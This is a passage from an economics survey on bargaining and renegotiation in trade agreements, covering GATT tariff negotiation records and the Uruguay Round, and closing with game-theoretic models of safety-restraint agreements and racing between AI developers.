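Compensation and renegotiation also matter when governments have the same information. Maggi and Staiger (2015), in *Optimal Design of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Renegotiation*, assume that both governments know how much protection is worth but cannot prove it to a court, and that part of any compensation is lost in the transfer.

Maggi and Staiger compare two kinds of contract. Under a liability rule, a government can protect an industry if it pays set damages. Under a property rule, one government holds a right, such as the right to free trade in a product, and the other can change the policy only by buying its consent. A 2011 draft of their paper *Optimal Design of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Renegotiation* classes Articles XIX and XXVIII of GATT as liability rules.

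Suppose that protection costs the exporting country 10, and that a fifth of every payment is lost. The importing country can protect its industry if it pays damages of 6, of which its partner receives 4.8. What happens depends on how much the importing country gains from protection:

| Gain from protection | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 6 | Free trade, with no payment |
| Between 6 and about 10.2 | The exporting country pays the importing country to keep free trade |
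| Above about 10.2 | The importing country protects its industry and pays the damages |

In the middle case, the importing country would rather pay the damages than accept free trade. But the exporting country would still lose 5.2 from protection after receiving damages, so it can afford to pay the importing country to accept free trade. Maggi and Staiger find that under the best contract, renegotiation always leads to freer trade. A government that raises a tariff and pays the set damages is acting under the contract, not renegotiating it.

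The best damages are lower than the partner's loss. Suppose the importing country gains either 2 or 18 from protection. Damages just above 2 are enough to discourage protection when the gain is 2, and they waste only about 0.4 when the gain is 18. Full compensation would require a payment of 12.5 and waste 2.5.

If the gain from protection never exceeds 8, a property rule that gives the exporting country a right to free trade is better still. The importing country would have to pay 12.5 to buy this right, so it never does, and nothing is wasted. In general, Maggi and Staiger find that great uncertainty about the gain favours liability rules, and that the best property rules are never renegotiated. Property rules become more attractive if renegotiation is costly. This last result reverses a standard conclusion in law and economics for parties that can pay each other without loss.

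Comparing these results with the earlier ones helps to separate the effects of private information from those of costly compensation.

| Result | Does it need private information? |
|---|---|
| A free escape clause adds nothing | Yes. If partners could observe pressure, they could treat a false claim as a breach. |
| Governments in an efficient agreement sometimes retaliate | Yes. With public information, the threat is enough. |
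| Damages should be less than the partner's loss | No. Costly compensation is enough. |
| Settlement talks sometimes fail | No. They can also fail when a policy is all or nothing, as in Maggi and Staiger's related work on disputes. |

Disputes and low damages are therefore weak evidence of private information. Retaliation that governments carry out is somewhat better evidence, though they may also retaliate because they made a mistake or because their agreement is inefficient.

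### Renegotiating the punishment

Retaliation deters cheating only if the governments do not cancel it. If they strike the same deal after a dispute as they would have without one, a government can cheat without fear of punishment, like a player in the prisoner's dilemma who expects to be forgiven.

Mikhail Klimenko, Garey Ramey and Joel Watson (2008) studied this problem in repeated trade negotiations. As Beshkar summarises their argument, the Dispute Settlement Body can support cooperation by defining how negotiations depend on present conditions and on each government's past actions. It does not need the power to punish. If the governments accept that the injured one may retaliate until they settle, that government negotiates from a stronger position and should get better terms. The settlement then takes the place of the fine in Miller and Watson's theory of disagreement. The approach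 fails if the governments can agree to ignore the dispute rules when they renegotiate, so the rules have to shape what both expect if the talks break down.

### Tariff wars as a way of learning

In the models so far, governments already have an agreement, and a conflict follows a claim or a breach. Bac and Raff (1997), in *A theory of trade concessions*, begin before any agreement, with two governments that have high tariffs. Each is either rigid and will never cut its tariff, or flexible and would cut it under the right conditions. Neither knows the other's type.

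If a flexible government were sure that its partner would never make a concession, it would cut its own tariff, because in the model a somewhat lower tariff is its best response. But it would do better still if its partner alone made a concession, so it has a reason to keep its tariff high and appear rigid.

A period without a concession makes each government more pessimistic about the other. Suppose a government initially believes there is an 80% chance that its partner is flexible, and that a flexible partner concedes with probability 0.3 in each period. After one period without a concession, its estimate falls to 74%, and with each further such period it falls to 66%, 58% and then 49%. A flexible government will eventually prefer conceding to waiting.

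Bac and Raff find that two flexible governments cut their tariffs together at once if they are patient or trade little with each other. In other cases, the outcome depends on their initial beliefs:

- If both think that the other is probably rigid, both cut their tariffs at once.
- If only one is pessimistic, it cuts its tariff alone and the other keeps a high tariff.
- If both are optimistic and also impatient, the conflict can drag on, because each expects the other to give in.

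Patience therefore shortens the conflict in Bac and Raff's model, whereas it lengthens the standoff in Fearon's. One likely reason is that Bac and Raff's patient governments can sustain a good reciprocal agreement, which makes waiting for a one-sided concession less attractive. The states in Fearon's model have no such compromise.

Bac and Raff list historical conflicts that ended in each of these ways. England gave way to the Dutch in 1617 after a three-year dispute over unfinished cloth, and Italy gave way to France in 1898 after a twelve-year tariff war. South Korea conceded immediately in a 1986 dispute with the United States over television programmes and films. These cases illustrate the outcomes but do not test the theory, since nobody measured what the governments believed about each other. Bac and Raff also acknowledge that they exaggerate the inflexibility of the rigid type. A government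 whose domestic pressures can change might also hold out because it hopes its partner will soon have more reason to settle.

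## What the record of trade negotiations shows

Bac and Raff could report how tariff wars ended, but not what the governments had offered each other along the way. Economists can now see the offers made in the first five GATT rounds, held between 1947 and 1961, because the WTO has declassified the bargaining records. More than 1,500 pairs of countries negotiated in these rounds and agreed over 70,000 tariff cuts. *Multilateral Tariff Bargaining* (Staiger 2018) describes the records, which contain the sequence of formal requests and offers in each negotiation and its outcome.

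If private information about political pressure makes tariff bargaining wasteful, these records should show governments opening with smaller cuts than they would be willing to make and improving their offers slowly. Some worthwhile deals should fail and others should come late. But each of these patterns could also have other causes, such as the time and expense of negotiating, the need for approval at home, or a government's hope that another country will make the concessions needed to obtain a tariff cut that benefits every exporter.

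### Offers at Torquay

Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2020), in *Multilateral Trade Bargaining*, studied the round that met in Torquay, England, in 1950–51. Over ten months, 37 countries held 299 separate bilateral negotiations, in three stages:

1. Each country asked its partners for the tariff cuts it wanted. Every participant could see these requests.
2. Each country made an initial offer to each partner, which only the two of them could see.
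3. Each pair exchanged counter-offers until they agreed or gave up. The outcome then became public, and countries had some freedom to adjust deals they had already concluded.

GATT's most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule requires a country to charge the same tariff on a product whichever member it comes from, so any tariff two members agreed on applied to all members.

The table uses Staiger's figures. The middle column counts a product once for each partner involved, and the last column counts the two directions of a negotiation separately.

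| Stage | Products | Cases of one country dealing with another |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 38,591 | 437 |
| Offers | 19,560 | 324 |
| Final tariff cuts | 13,030 | 259 |

In 80% of cases where one country made offers to another, it granted that partner at least one tariff cut. A third of the product offers ended without agreement. This share overstates the failures, because a country could offer the same cut to several partners and settle with only one. When each product is counted once per importing country, 71% of those offered ended in a tariff cut.

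The records do not show how many of the remaining failures were wasteful. Larsen could estimate what a used car was worth to buyers because an auction preceded each negotiation. No comparable evidence exists for a tariff on lawn mowers, so a withdrawn offer may mean either that the two governments missed a worthwhile deal or that no such deal existed.

A government that wants to hide how much it would concede should open with a low offer, just as the seller in Chatterjee and Samuelson's game asks for more than his cost. According to a 1966 account by Curzon that Staiger quotes, bilateral tariff talks worked this way before GATT. Countries opened with very low offers and meant to raise them gradually, so no country knew when its partner had reached its limit. Under GATT, Curzon wrote, governments opened with their maximum offers and withdrew some of them as partners rejected their requests.

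The Torquay records largely fit this description. Countries made an average of only 1.8 offers to each partner. When a country made a counter-proposal, it changed its offer and not its request 82% of the time. On average, countries requested tariffs at 55% of their existing level, first offers were at 82%, and final tariffs were at 81%. These averages cover different sets of products, but Staiger also reports that countries rarely deepened an offer on a given product. They adjusted their offers mostly by removing products. Italy, for example, withdrew most of the products in its first offer to the United States, and the United States withdrew some of its own.

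Countries also volunteered concessions. Nearly half of the product offers were for products that the partner had not requested, and 29% of the products on offer were ones that no country had requested. A government saving concessions to trade later would be unlikely to make such offers. However, some of them may have been padding that conceded little and made a government look generous.

On average, countries later modified their agreements on only 3.5% of products within the round. Rare renegotiation does not prove that renegotiating was difficult, as Strulovici warned about contracts in general. The governments may have waited to conclude a deal until they expected it to last.

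### Why a government might offer honestly

Bagwell and colleagues describe the pattern at Torquay as a lack of strategic behaviour and suggest that it came from combining MFN with reciprocity. In GATT practice, reciprocity means that negotiated tariff changes should raise a country's imports and exports by the same value. *Multilateral Trade Bargaining and Dominant Strategies*, by Bagwell and Staiger, sets out the argument in a model with three countries and two goods. In this model, governments that must follow both rules have a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do.

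Suppose governments A and B can only increase trade with each other dollar for dollar. On these terms, A wants $100 million more trade in each direction and B wants $60 million more. The government that wants less determines the volume, so they settle on $60 million. If A claimed to want $150 million, it would still get $60 million, and if it claimed to want $40 million, it would get only $40 million. B gets what it wants by telling the truth. Each government's political pressures are private, but neither can use this private information to get better terms, because the terms are fixed.

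The renegotiation rules help keep the governments honest. Suppose A pressed B into agreeing to $100 million. B could later raise its tariffs enough to cut its imports by $40 million, and A could respond only by withdrawing concessions of the same value. Both would be back at $60 million, so A would gain nothing by pressing. In most of the models in earlier sections, renegotiation weakens a threat that keeps someone honest, but here it removes the reward for hard bargaining because the rules fix the terms on which either side can reopen the deal.

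This explains why governments would open with their largest offers and then withdraw some of them. For example, government A offers tariff cuts that would produce $100 million of trade, finds that government B wants only $60 million, and withdraws cuts worth the other $40 million.

However, reciprocity also prevents A from giving B better terms in return for more trade, even when A would be happy to do so. The resulting loss resembles the one from fixing a price in advance. Bagwell and Staiger show that the outcome is efficient, by the governments' own standards, only if world prices start at their "politically optimal" level, which is roughly where they would be if no government used its tariffs to push down what foreign exporters receive. The Torquay pattern is therefore compatible with a large loss due to private information, because the governments may have avoided bluffing by accepting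 rules that prevented some good deals.

Other explanations also fit:

- The records may be incomplete. They contain every initial offer and every final agreement, but Bagwell and colleagues are less sure that they contain every counter-offer in between. Haggling over lunch would leave no trace.
- Haggling is expensive. The talks averaged about 65 product offers each, and delegations had ten months for all of them. A delegation might make one serious offer per product simply to finish in time.
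- The governments had met in Geneva and Annecy a few years earlier and could expect to meet again. A reputation for bluffing might have cost more than a good bluff would gain.

Governments asked for cuts averaging 45% but received offers on only 27% of the products in their requests. This large gap suggests that they bargained strategically in some respects. They lost nothing by asking for too much, so their requests were probably a poor guide to what they would accept.

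### Whether governments waited for others to pay

Free-riding is the standard explanation for disappointing trade talks. If the United States cuts its tariff on lawn mowers in a deal with Britain, the lower tariff applies to Swedish lawn mowers too. Sweden may therefore offer nothing and wait, and Britain may be unwilling to make concessions for a benefit it has to share. Free-riding could prevent deals even if every government knew everything about the others.

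The American talks with Britain broke down midway through the Torquay round. Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2015) used the breakdown as a natural experiment in *Multilateral Trade Bargaining*, an earlier version that covers only the American negotiations. Other countries had expected to benefit from any American concessions to Britain, and after the breakdown they withdrew some of their own offers to the United States. The United States became more likely to put the products it had been discussing with Britain into new offers to these countries.

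A pure free rider would have offered nothing for benefits it would receive anyway, so it would have had nothing to withdraw. These countries seem to have been offering concessions in return for the side benefits of other governments' deals. GATT officials claimed this at the time. Such indirect exchange matters because direct exchanges are often impossible. If A wants a concession from B, B wants one from C, and C wants one from A, no two of them can make a balanced deal, but all three can. The evidence comes from only one breakdown, though, and the other countries may have had further reasons to revise their offers late in the round.

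The same version also examined which products the United States made offers on and which offers succeeded. Bagwell and colleagues found no sign of a major free-rider problem in either the offers or the failures. Such a problem would be expected to appear where many small exporters shared the American market or where important exporters were absent from Torquay. The United States was more likely to make an offer, and the offer was more likely to succeed, where it had more market power and so could push more of the cost of a tariff onto foreigners. This supports the basic explanation of why governments want tariff agreements, but it has no bearing on how much they hide from each other.

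The lack of free-riding may be partly due to GATT's principal supplier rule, under which a country usually negotiates each tariff with the largest exporter of the product. At Torquay, an importing country bargained over a given tariff with only 1.25 exporting countries on average. The largest exporter gets most of the benefit from a cut, so it has a reason to offer concessions in return even if other exporters also benefit.

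### What delay at Torquay can reveal

Governments made few offers but took a long time to accept them. Staiger reports that the gap between the last offer and the first agreement averaged almost 12 weeks, with a maximum of about 26. In models such as Cramton's, a party with a strong position delays to prove its strength, so these gaps could be a sign of private information.

Zeng (2018), in *Essays in International Trade Policy*, tested a version of this idea on the Torquay records. An importing country offers a tariff cut, and two exporting countries must together reciprocate with their own cuts. Each exporting government knows privately whether the pressure from its exporters is high or low. A government under high pressure wants a larger increase in exports, so one under low pressure is tempted to claim that its pressure is high too. A government proves that the pressure is high by waiting,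 because the round may end without a deal and a government under low pressure would not take that risk for the larger increase.

Zeng keeps reciprocity in the original negotiation but drops the right to renegotiate on reciprocal terms. In practice, governments generally had to wait three years after the talks ended to use that right, although safeguards had no such waiting period. Without the right, governments can again bargain over the volume of trade and are again tempted to exaggerate.

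The larger exporter makes the first offer, and the other replies. A smaller exporter does not need to wait as long to prove its type, so the model predicts a shorter wait between the first offer and the final agreement when one exporter is more dominant. Zeng measures dominance by adding up the squares of the exporters' market shares, so two equal exporters score 0.5 and a pair with shares of 90% and 10% scores 0.82. The wait before the first offer, by contrast, rises and then falls as one exporter becomes more dominant.

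Zeng found some support for the prediction in the American tariff offers, where trade data made it possible to calculate the score for each product. The result also held for the whole round with a substitute measure that did not need trade data.

This is the most direct evidence from Torquay that private information slowed the talks, but it is fairly weak. Zeng observed market shares and dates but not political pressure, and so tested only one consequence of the model. Two exporters of similar size could also take longer to agree on how to share the burden of a deal when neither is hiding anything. Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu, whose work Zeng discusses, showed that a sale can be delayed when every buyer waits for another to pay for something that benefits them all.

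Much of the waiting also has simpler explanations. Staiger notes that offers often lay dormant until other negotiations were concluding, after which the pair settled with a single modification. Countries that counted on side benefits from other deals had to see those deals before settling. Negotiators who needed approval at home may also have preferred to wait until they could present exporters' gains alongside the losses of protected industries. Neither explanation requires private information about political pressure, although both involve uncertainty about what others will do.

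A sharper test would be whether the governments that waited longest got the largest increases in exports. Under the signalling model they should have, just as longer strikes should end in lower wages. The evidence on strikes is mixed, so the model's prediction may not hold for tariff talks.

Zeng's model suggests another benefit of the principal supplier rule. Under plausible conditions, letting the largest exporter go first shortens the total delay. If so, the rule reduces both free-riding and the time governments spend proving how much pressure they are under, which makes the two explanations even harder to separate.

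Later rounds took much longer. The Uruguay Round lasted from 1986 to 1994, and when Zeng wrote in 2018, the Doha Round had been under way for about sixteen years and was effectively suspended. Political pressure was presumably private in all these rounds, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. The bargaining procedure does not seem to explain it fully either, because the Doha talks on services used a request-and-offer procedure much like Torquay's. The later rounds also covered far more than tariffs, including services, intellectual property and farm subsidies, which are harder to exchange dollar for dollar. This broader scope would weaken the fixed terms that may have led governments to bargain honestly in 1950, but it would also make negotiating take more effort and give more domestic groups a reason to object.

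### How much the Uruguay Round left undone

The Torquay records contain offers but not welfare. Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2021), in *Quantitative Analysis of Multiparty Tariff Negotiations*, estimated how much of the possible gain governments achieved in the Uruguay Round, the last that GATT completed. They worked in four steps:

1. They built a model of world trade with 49 traded sectors and fitted it to data from 1990. The model calculates each country's real income for any set of tariffs.
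2. They assumed that each pair of negotiating countries reached the best deal available to the two of them, given their bargaining power and all the other deals. If a pair failed to agree, the tariffs it was discussing would stay at their 1990 levels.
3. They chose the bargaining powers that best reproduced the tariffs countries actually charged in 2000.
4. They recalculated world income under other tariffs and other bargaining rules.

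In the model, the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada bargain over non-agricultural tariffs. The table compares the outcomes. Its Uruguay Round figure is one-fifth of the largest possible gain, the share that Bagwell and colleagues report.

| Tariffs | World real income compared with 1990 |
|---|---|
| Each country sets its own tariffs without cooperating | −0.50% |
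| Uruguay Round without the MFN rule | −0.02% |
| Uruguay Round as it happened | about +0.07% |
| Zero tariffs | +0.17% |
| Tariffs that maximise world income | +0.34% |

The earlier GATT rounds had secured about 60% of the possible gains over the uncooperative tariffs by 1990. The Uruguay Round raised this to about 68%, leaving almost a third unrealized. An earlier version of the estimate, which Staiger presented in 2018, allowed governments to compensate each other at a cost. In that version, the earlier rounds together secured about a third of the gains and the Uruguay Round secured another third, or about half of what was available in 1990. The published version rules out compensation, uses a different trade model and gives only a fifth of what was available in 1990, so the result is sensitive to how the model is built.

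Bagwell and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule. When two countries cut tariffs under MFN, exporters elsewhere also benefit, though their countries give nothing in return, and the pair ignores this benefit when it decides how far to cut. But abandoning MFN would have been worse. Pairs would then have cut their tariffs on each other's goods much further, taking sales from countries outside the deal and shifting trade towards suppliers with higher costs. Each deal would have looked good to the pair making it, but together the deals would have wiped out the gains from the round.

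This is strong evidence that tariff bargaining can fall far short of efficiency without private information, since the model contains none. It does not show that private information was harmless. The model assumes that each pair reaches the best deal available to it, so no pair loses a deal through bluffing, and the entire shortfall is attributed to effects between pairs. If bluffing had made the actual cuts smaller, part of that effect would have shown up in the estimated bargaining powers.

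The tariffs that maximise world income would lower real income by 3.06% in the European Union and 1.15% in Australia, so neither would agree to them without compensation. Even zero tariffs would lower real income by 0.09% in both the United States and the European Union, because the prices of their exports would fall relative to those of their imports. When governments cannot pay each other, the participation constraint rules out many outcomes that would raise world income. The Uruguay Round achieved about 40% of the gain in world income that zero tariffs would bring.

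Bagwell and colleagues assume that governments care only about national income, partly because political concerns are difficult to add to the trade model. If real governments put extra weight on protected producers, as in Bagwell's tariff model, some of the tariffs that remained after 1994 were not failures by the governments' own standards, and the true shortfall was smaller.

The free-riding explanation appears to conflict with the evidence from Torquay, where the same economists found no major free-rider problem. This is partly because their assumptions differed. They interpreted the Torquay records as the result of MFN and reciprocity together, which in their theory remove the effects of one pair's deal on others. The Uruguay model includes MFN and the principal supplier rule but not reciprocity, so free-riding is an almost automatic result of the model, not something they observed in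 the negotiations. The Torquay finding comes from actual offers, but only American ones, from a single round more than thirty years earlier.

### Caps and the tariffs governments charge

The last sign to look for is a gap between the tariff a government may charge and the tariff it actually charges. Bagwell's model predicts such gaps, with larger ones where political pressures last longer and soon after a government joins the system.

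Most industrialised countries set tariffs exactly at the cap on the vast majority of their products. In many emerging and especially developing countries, tariffs are often well below the cap. These gaps match Bagwell's prediction about late joiners. The lack of a gap in industrialised countries is harder to interpret, since their political pressures surely also vary.

Their governments may hide weakness by always charging the cap, as in the pooling agreements of Bagwell's model. More likely, the caps are now so low that every government would like to charge more. Bagwell and colleagues estimate that, without cooperation, American tariffs on the products under negotiation would have averaged 17.5% and European ones 21.9%. The actual averages for non-agricultural products in 2000 were 3.2% and 4.1%. A government whose cap is that far below the tariff it would choose will charge the cap whether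 the pressure on it is high or low. The cap then works like a fixed tariff commitment, and the freedom to go lower has little value.

The gaps between tariff caps and applied tariffs in developing countries can also be explained without private information. A country with a small market cannot push much of the cost of its tariffs onto foreign exporters, so its partners gain little by negotiating a lower cap. Under the principal supplier rule, a country that is not the largest supplier of any good to any partner also has little to bargain with. Caps may have stayed high because no partner thought lowering them was worth a concession.

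The two explanations differ in how tariffs should move under the cap. If the gap is there to accommodate changing pressures, governments should raise their tariffs towards the cap when an industry is in trouble and lower them afterwards. If nobody bothered to negotiate the cap, tariffs could stay far below it for decades, or fall for reasons unrelated to trade talks. Between 1990 and 2000, average tariffs fell from 15.0% to 8.3% in Asia outside Japan and South Korea, but barely changed in Latin America and the Caribbean, from 12.9% to 12.8%. Neither group bargains in the Uruguay Round model, so governments in Asia may have cut their tariffs largely for their own reasons. However, averages ten years apart cannot show whether tariffs rose and fell with political pressure in between.

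## Safety agreements between firms with private risk levels: what the models imply

Competing firms that build a dangerous product can promise each other restraint, much as governments promise to cap tariffs. Two AI developers, for example, might each promise to hold back any system that turns out to be unsafe. No court would enforce such a promise, and often only a system's developer would know how risky it was. The theory of self-enforcing agreements applies here, but several assumptions behind its results on tariffs do not.

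### How safety promises differ from tariff promises

In Bagwell's tariff model, a government's political pressure is private and matters only to that government. A tariff of 0.105 harms the partner equally whatever the reason for it. A developer's hidden risk also affects its rivals, because one firm's accident can turn customers and regulators against all of them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses how an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, would damage the whole industry's reputation. A developer therefore needs some idea of its rival's risk to work out what an agreement is worth to it.

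A breach is also harder to detect than in a tariff agreement, where anyone can compare a tariff with its cap. A developer that keeps releasing systems may be breaking its promise, or it may be keeping it because the systems are safe.

A large enough accident could ruin both developers and leave nobody to resume the agreement, whereas two governments can end a tariff war and cooperate again. That risk gives each developer a reason for restraint even without a promise. It also makes some threats hard to believe, because a developer that punishes its rival by racing endangers itself.

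As with tariffs, "efficient" here means best for the parties to the agreement. If releasing a system would make each of two developers lose 1 and the public lose 100, and holding it back would make its developer lose 4, the two developers would agree never to hold a system back.

Evidence is easier to provide than in the tariff case, because a developer can let outsiders test its system, while a government cannot prove how much it minds disappointing an industry. Payments are harder to arrange, because competition law would probably treat paying a rival to hold back a product as collusion. It would probably treat trading market share, which worked well in the earlier cartel examples, the same way.

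### A promise to hold back risky systems

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, two developers each have one new system per period. Each system is equally likely to be high-risk or low-risk, whatever happened before, and only its developer knows which. A developer can pause, holding its system back for that period, at a cost of 4 in lost business. Releasing a high-risk system costs its developer and the rival an average of 3 each. This average could come from a 1% chance of an accident that would cost each firm 300, so a period without an accident does not show that a system was safe. A low-risk system does no harm.

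A firm that pauses a high-risk system loses 4, but the pause saves the two firms 6 in total, so it is efficient. The firm gets only half of that saving, however, so it would rather release the system. Without an agreement, each firm loses an average of 3 a period, half from its own systems and half from its rival's. If both firms pause every high-risk system, each loses an average of 2. The agreement is therefore worth an average of 1 a period to each firm, while a firm that breaks it by releasing a high-risk system gains 1 immediately.

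Without any check, the promise has no effect, because a developer with a high-risk system will call it low-risk. Suppose an auditor examines every released system, and the agreement ends for good if the auditor exposes a breach. If the auditor catches every breach, a developer that cheats loses 1 in every later period, and the promise holds if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. δ must be at least 0.8 if the auditor catches one breach in four, and at least about 0.91 if the auditor catches one in ten.

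The developers could renegotiate instead of carrying out the threat to end the agreement, since each loses 2 under it and 3 without it. A penance like the one in the prisoner's dilemma can replace that threat. For one period, the offender keeps pausing its high-risk systems while the injured developer releases whatever it has. The offender then loses 3.5 instead of 2, and the injured developer loses 1.5 instead of 2, so it will insist on the penance. This deters cheating if the auditor catches every breach and δ is at least 2/3. If the auditor catches only one breach in four, a cheat loses just 0.375 on average from the penance, which is too little to deter cheating however patient the developers are. The penance also allows the injured developer to make unsafe releases.

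Developers could do without an auditor by adopting a quota, as the hospitals did with their shared scanner. Each developer must pause exactly once in every two periods, and the other can see whether it does. A developer with a high-risk system in the first period has a net loss of 1 if it pauses immediately. If it waits, it must pause in the second period, when its average net loss is 2.5 because its next system may be safe. It therefore pauses the risky system if δ is at least 0.4.

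The quota still makes developers pause some safe systems and allows some risky ones to proceed. It also has to hold in the worst case, when a developer must pause a safe system and lose the full 4 to keep the agreement in force.

| Arrangement | Average loss per developer | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 3.00 | Any |
| Pause if risky, every breach caught, permanent breakdown | 2.00 | 0.50 |
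| Pause if risky, every breach caught, one period of penance | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Pause if risky, one breach in four caught, permanent breakdown | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| One pause every two periods, no auditor | 2.75 | 0.94 |

A poor auditor therefore does better than this quota on both counts. Longer blocks help. If the developers could plan 20 periods at once and pause in ten of them, the average loss would fall to about 2.26. But a developer that became safer would still have to pause half the time under the quota.

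### When risk levels last

A developer's risk level may depend on its methods, staff and security, which change slowly. Suppose now that each developer's risk level is permanent and the auditor catches every breach. After one period, each developer knows the other's risk level. If both are high-risk, the agreement saves each 2 a period, and it holds if δ is at least 1/3.

If only one firm is high-risk, the agreement fails no matter how patient the firms are. The low-risk firm won't harm its rival whether or not the agreement holds, so the high-risk firm gains 1 per period by breaking its promise and loses nothing. Tariff caps fail in the same way when a government learns that its partner will always be under low pressure.

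In the tariff case, some low-pressure governments could hide their weakness by charging the cap. A safe developer that wanted to look risky would have to pause harmless systems, losing 4 a period to avoid a loss of 3.

As with tariffs, parties that are patient enough can keep the agreement if types change occasionally. The discount factor δ must be at least about 0.61 if the chance of change each period is 25%, 0.80 if it is 10%, and 0.98 if it is 1%.

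A payment from the safe developer to the risky one would solve the problem even for permanent types. The safe developer would pay up to 3 a period for the risky one to pause, and the risky one would lose only 1 on balance by pausing. A safe developer would not be tempted to claim to be risky to get the payment, because it would lose 4 by pausing. However, the payment would weaken the reward for becoming safe. With a payment of 2, a developer that goes from high-risk to low-risk gains 2 a period, compared with 3 if there were no agreement.

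Such a transfer can take forms other than money. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a self-enforcing pact in which the lagging competitor agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to a similar bargain, in which countries that forgo nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The pact depends on the leader having something to share that does not strengthen its rival in the race itself.

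Insurance might be another channel. Trout proposes a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual company owned by the developers it covers, for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. In the illustration, pausing would be worthwhile if the premium rose by slightly more than 1 for each high-risk release. If the insurer could identify only one such release in four, the premium would have to rise by slightly more than 4 for each one it identified. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, does not expect such an insurer to appear on its own and argues that governments would have to require the cover. With that requirement, the agreement would no longer be purely self-enforcing.

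### Whether developers would disclose their risk anyway

If developers can prove how safe their systems are, competition might make them do it without any agreement. Suppose that a developer's risk is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, that any developer can prove its figure at no cost, and that customers prefer safer systems. If nobody published, customers would assume an average risk of 1.5, so developers with a risk of 0 or 1 would do better to publish. Customers would then assume an average risk of 2.5 for those who stayed silent, so developers with a risk of 2 would publish too. Only those with a risk of 3 would stay silent, and customers could infer their risk from that. Economists call this process unravelling.

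Disclosure is incomplete if some developers cannot prove their risk level. Tests for many AI risks are immature, so suppose that half of all developers, whatever their risk, cannot yet do so. Customers who see no figure will then estimate the risk at about 1.83. Developers with a risk of 0 or 1 still publish if they can, but those with a risk of 2 or 3 can stay silent and be mistaken for firms that have no proof. Better tests would therefore improve disclosure by producing more evidence and by making customers more suspicious of silence.

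Unravelling also assumes that every developer wants to look safe. Under a self-enforcing agreement with lasting types, a safe developer has a reason to hide that it is safe. When it releases a system, it must show that the release was not a breach, and from that proof a risky rival learns that it need not fear retaliation. An auditor that reported only breaches would still reveal that the developer is safe, because only a safe developer can release a system without a breach.

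### Racing and pacing when everyone knows the danger

The most developed model of restraint between AI firms has no private information about risk or capability in its basic version. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two developers that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from speed 0 (pausing) to speed 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger until the more capable developer passes the threshold. After that, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can occur, and its chance per unit of time, the hazard, may grow with the developer's distance past the threshold. Pacing means developing at speed g, the speed at which safety research advances.

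A developer's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is greater than β. If both developers race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so racing is worth the danger to the pair only if the hazard is lower than this amount. If its rival will race in any case, a developer that slows down loses (1 − g)α in profit growth, because the rival's progress hurts it either way.

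These two amounts are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main result. Because the actual hazard may vary, they compare the cutoffs with the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same. They concentrate on equilibria in which each developer responds only to the current positions, and find three regions:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps the developers pacing for ever.
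- If it is between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0. The effective hazard is 0.9. By their formulas, pacing is worth 0.400 per unit of a developer's initial profit and racing is worth 0.345, so both developers prefer to pace. But suppose one developer is slightly ahead, at the threshold, and expects its rival to race whatever happens. It gets 0.3396 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races, and 0.3448 if it races at once. It therefore races, and so does its rival.

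In this middle region, a developer does not gain by leaving a pacing agreement that its rival will keep, so the problem is assuring each developer that the other will keep it. Talking should help, as it did in Cooper and Kühn's experiments, because both developers would choose pacing if they could decide together.

Faster safety progress favours pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 would halve both cutoffs, to 0.25 and 0.5, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium. But safety research advances by itself in the model, so developers cannot speed it up by spending more. The only cost of a disaster in the model is the firms' lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took wider losses into account.

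The pacing equilibrium does not depend on a threat that both firms would want to cancel. A developer that has pulled ahead may pause and let its rival catch up, after which both pace again. This works only near the threshold. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the formulas imply that two tied developers should wait for safety research to catch up only if they are less than about 0.06 ahead of it. Beyond that, waiting gives up too much growth while the danger continues, so both would rather keep racing. A promise to pause may therefore fail because the firms made it too late.

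### How much hidden progress pacing can survive

Developers usually have systems in-house that their rivals have not seen. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it. Once deployed, the system becomes visible to rivals, earns money and creates risk. A developer that secretly abandons pacing can race for the whole lag before its rival reacts, and it keeps the lead it has built. Capability is hidden for a time in this model, but both firms still know exactly how risk depends on it.

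They prove that if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, pacing survives in the middle region only up to a certain lag. Their formula gives the figures below for constant hazards, with the other values as in the example. Pacing is worth 0.400 in every row.

| Constant hazard | Value of racing | Equilibria without a lag | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.417 | Racing only | None |
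| 0.60 | 0.385 | Both | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | Both | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.345 | Both | 0.61 |
| 1.10 | 0.323 | Pacing only | Any |

The units of time have no calendar length, but one can express the lag as the extra earnings a developer gains by racing unanswered. At a hazard of 0.90, a developer that races unanswered for 0.61 units earns about 84% more than it would have by pacing, and any longer lag would make cheating worthwhile. At a hazard of 0.60, pacing remains worthwhile only if that advantage is at most about 9%. Disclosure therefore matters most when the danger is only just great enough to justify restraint.

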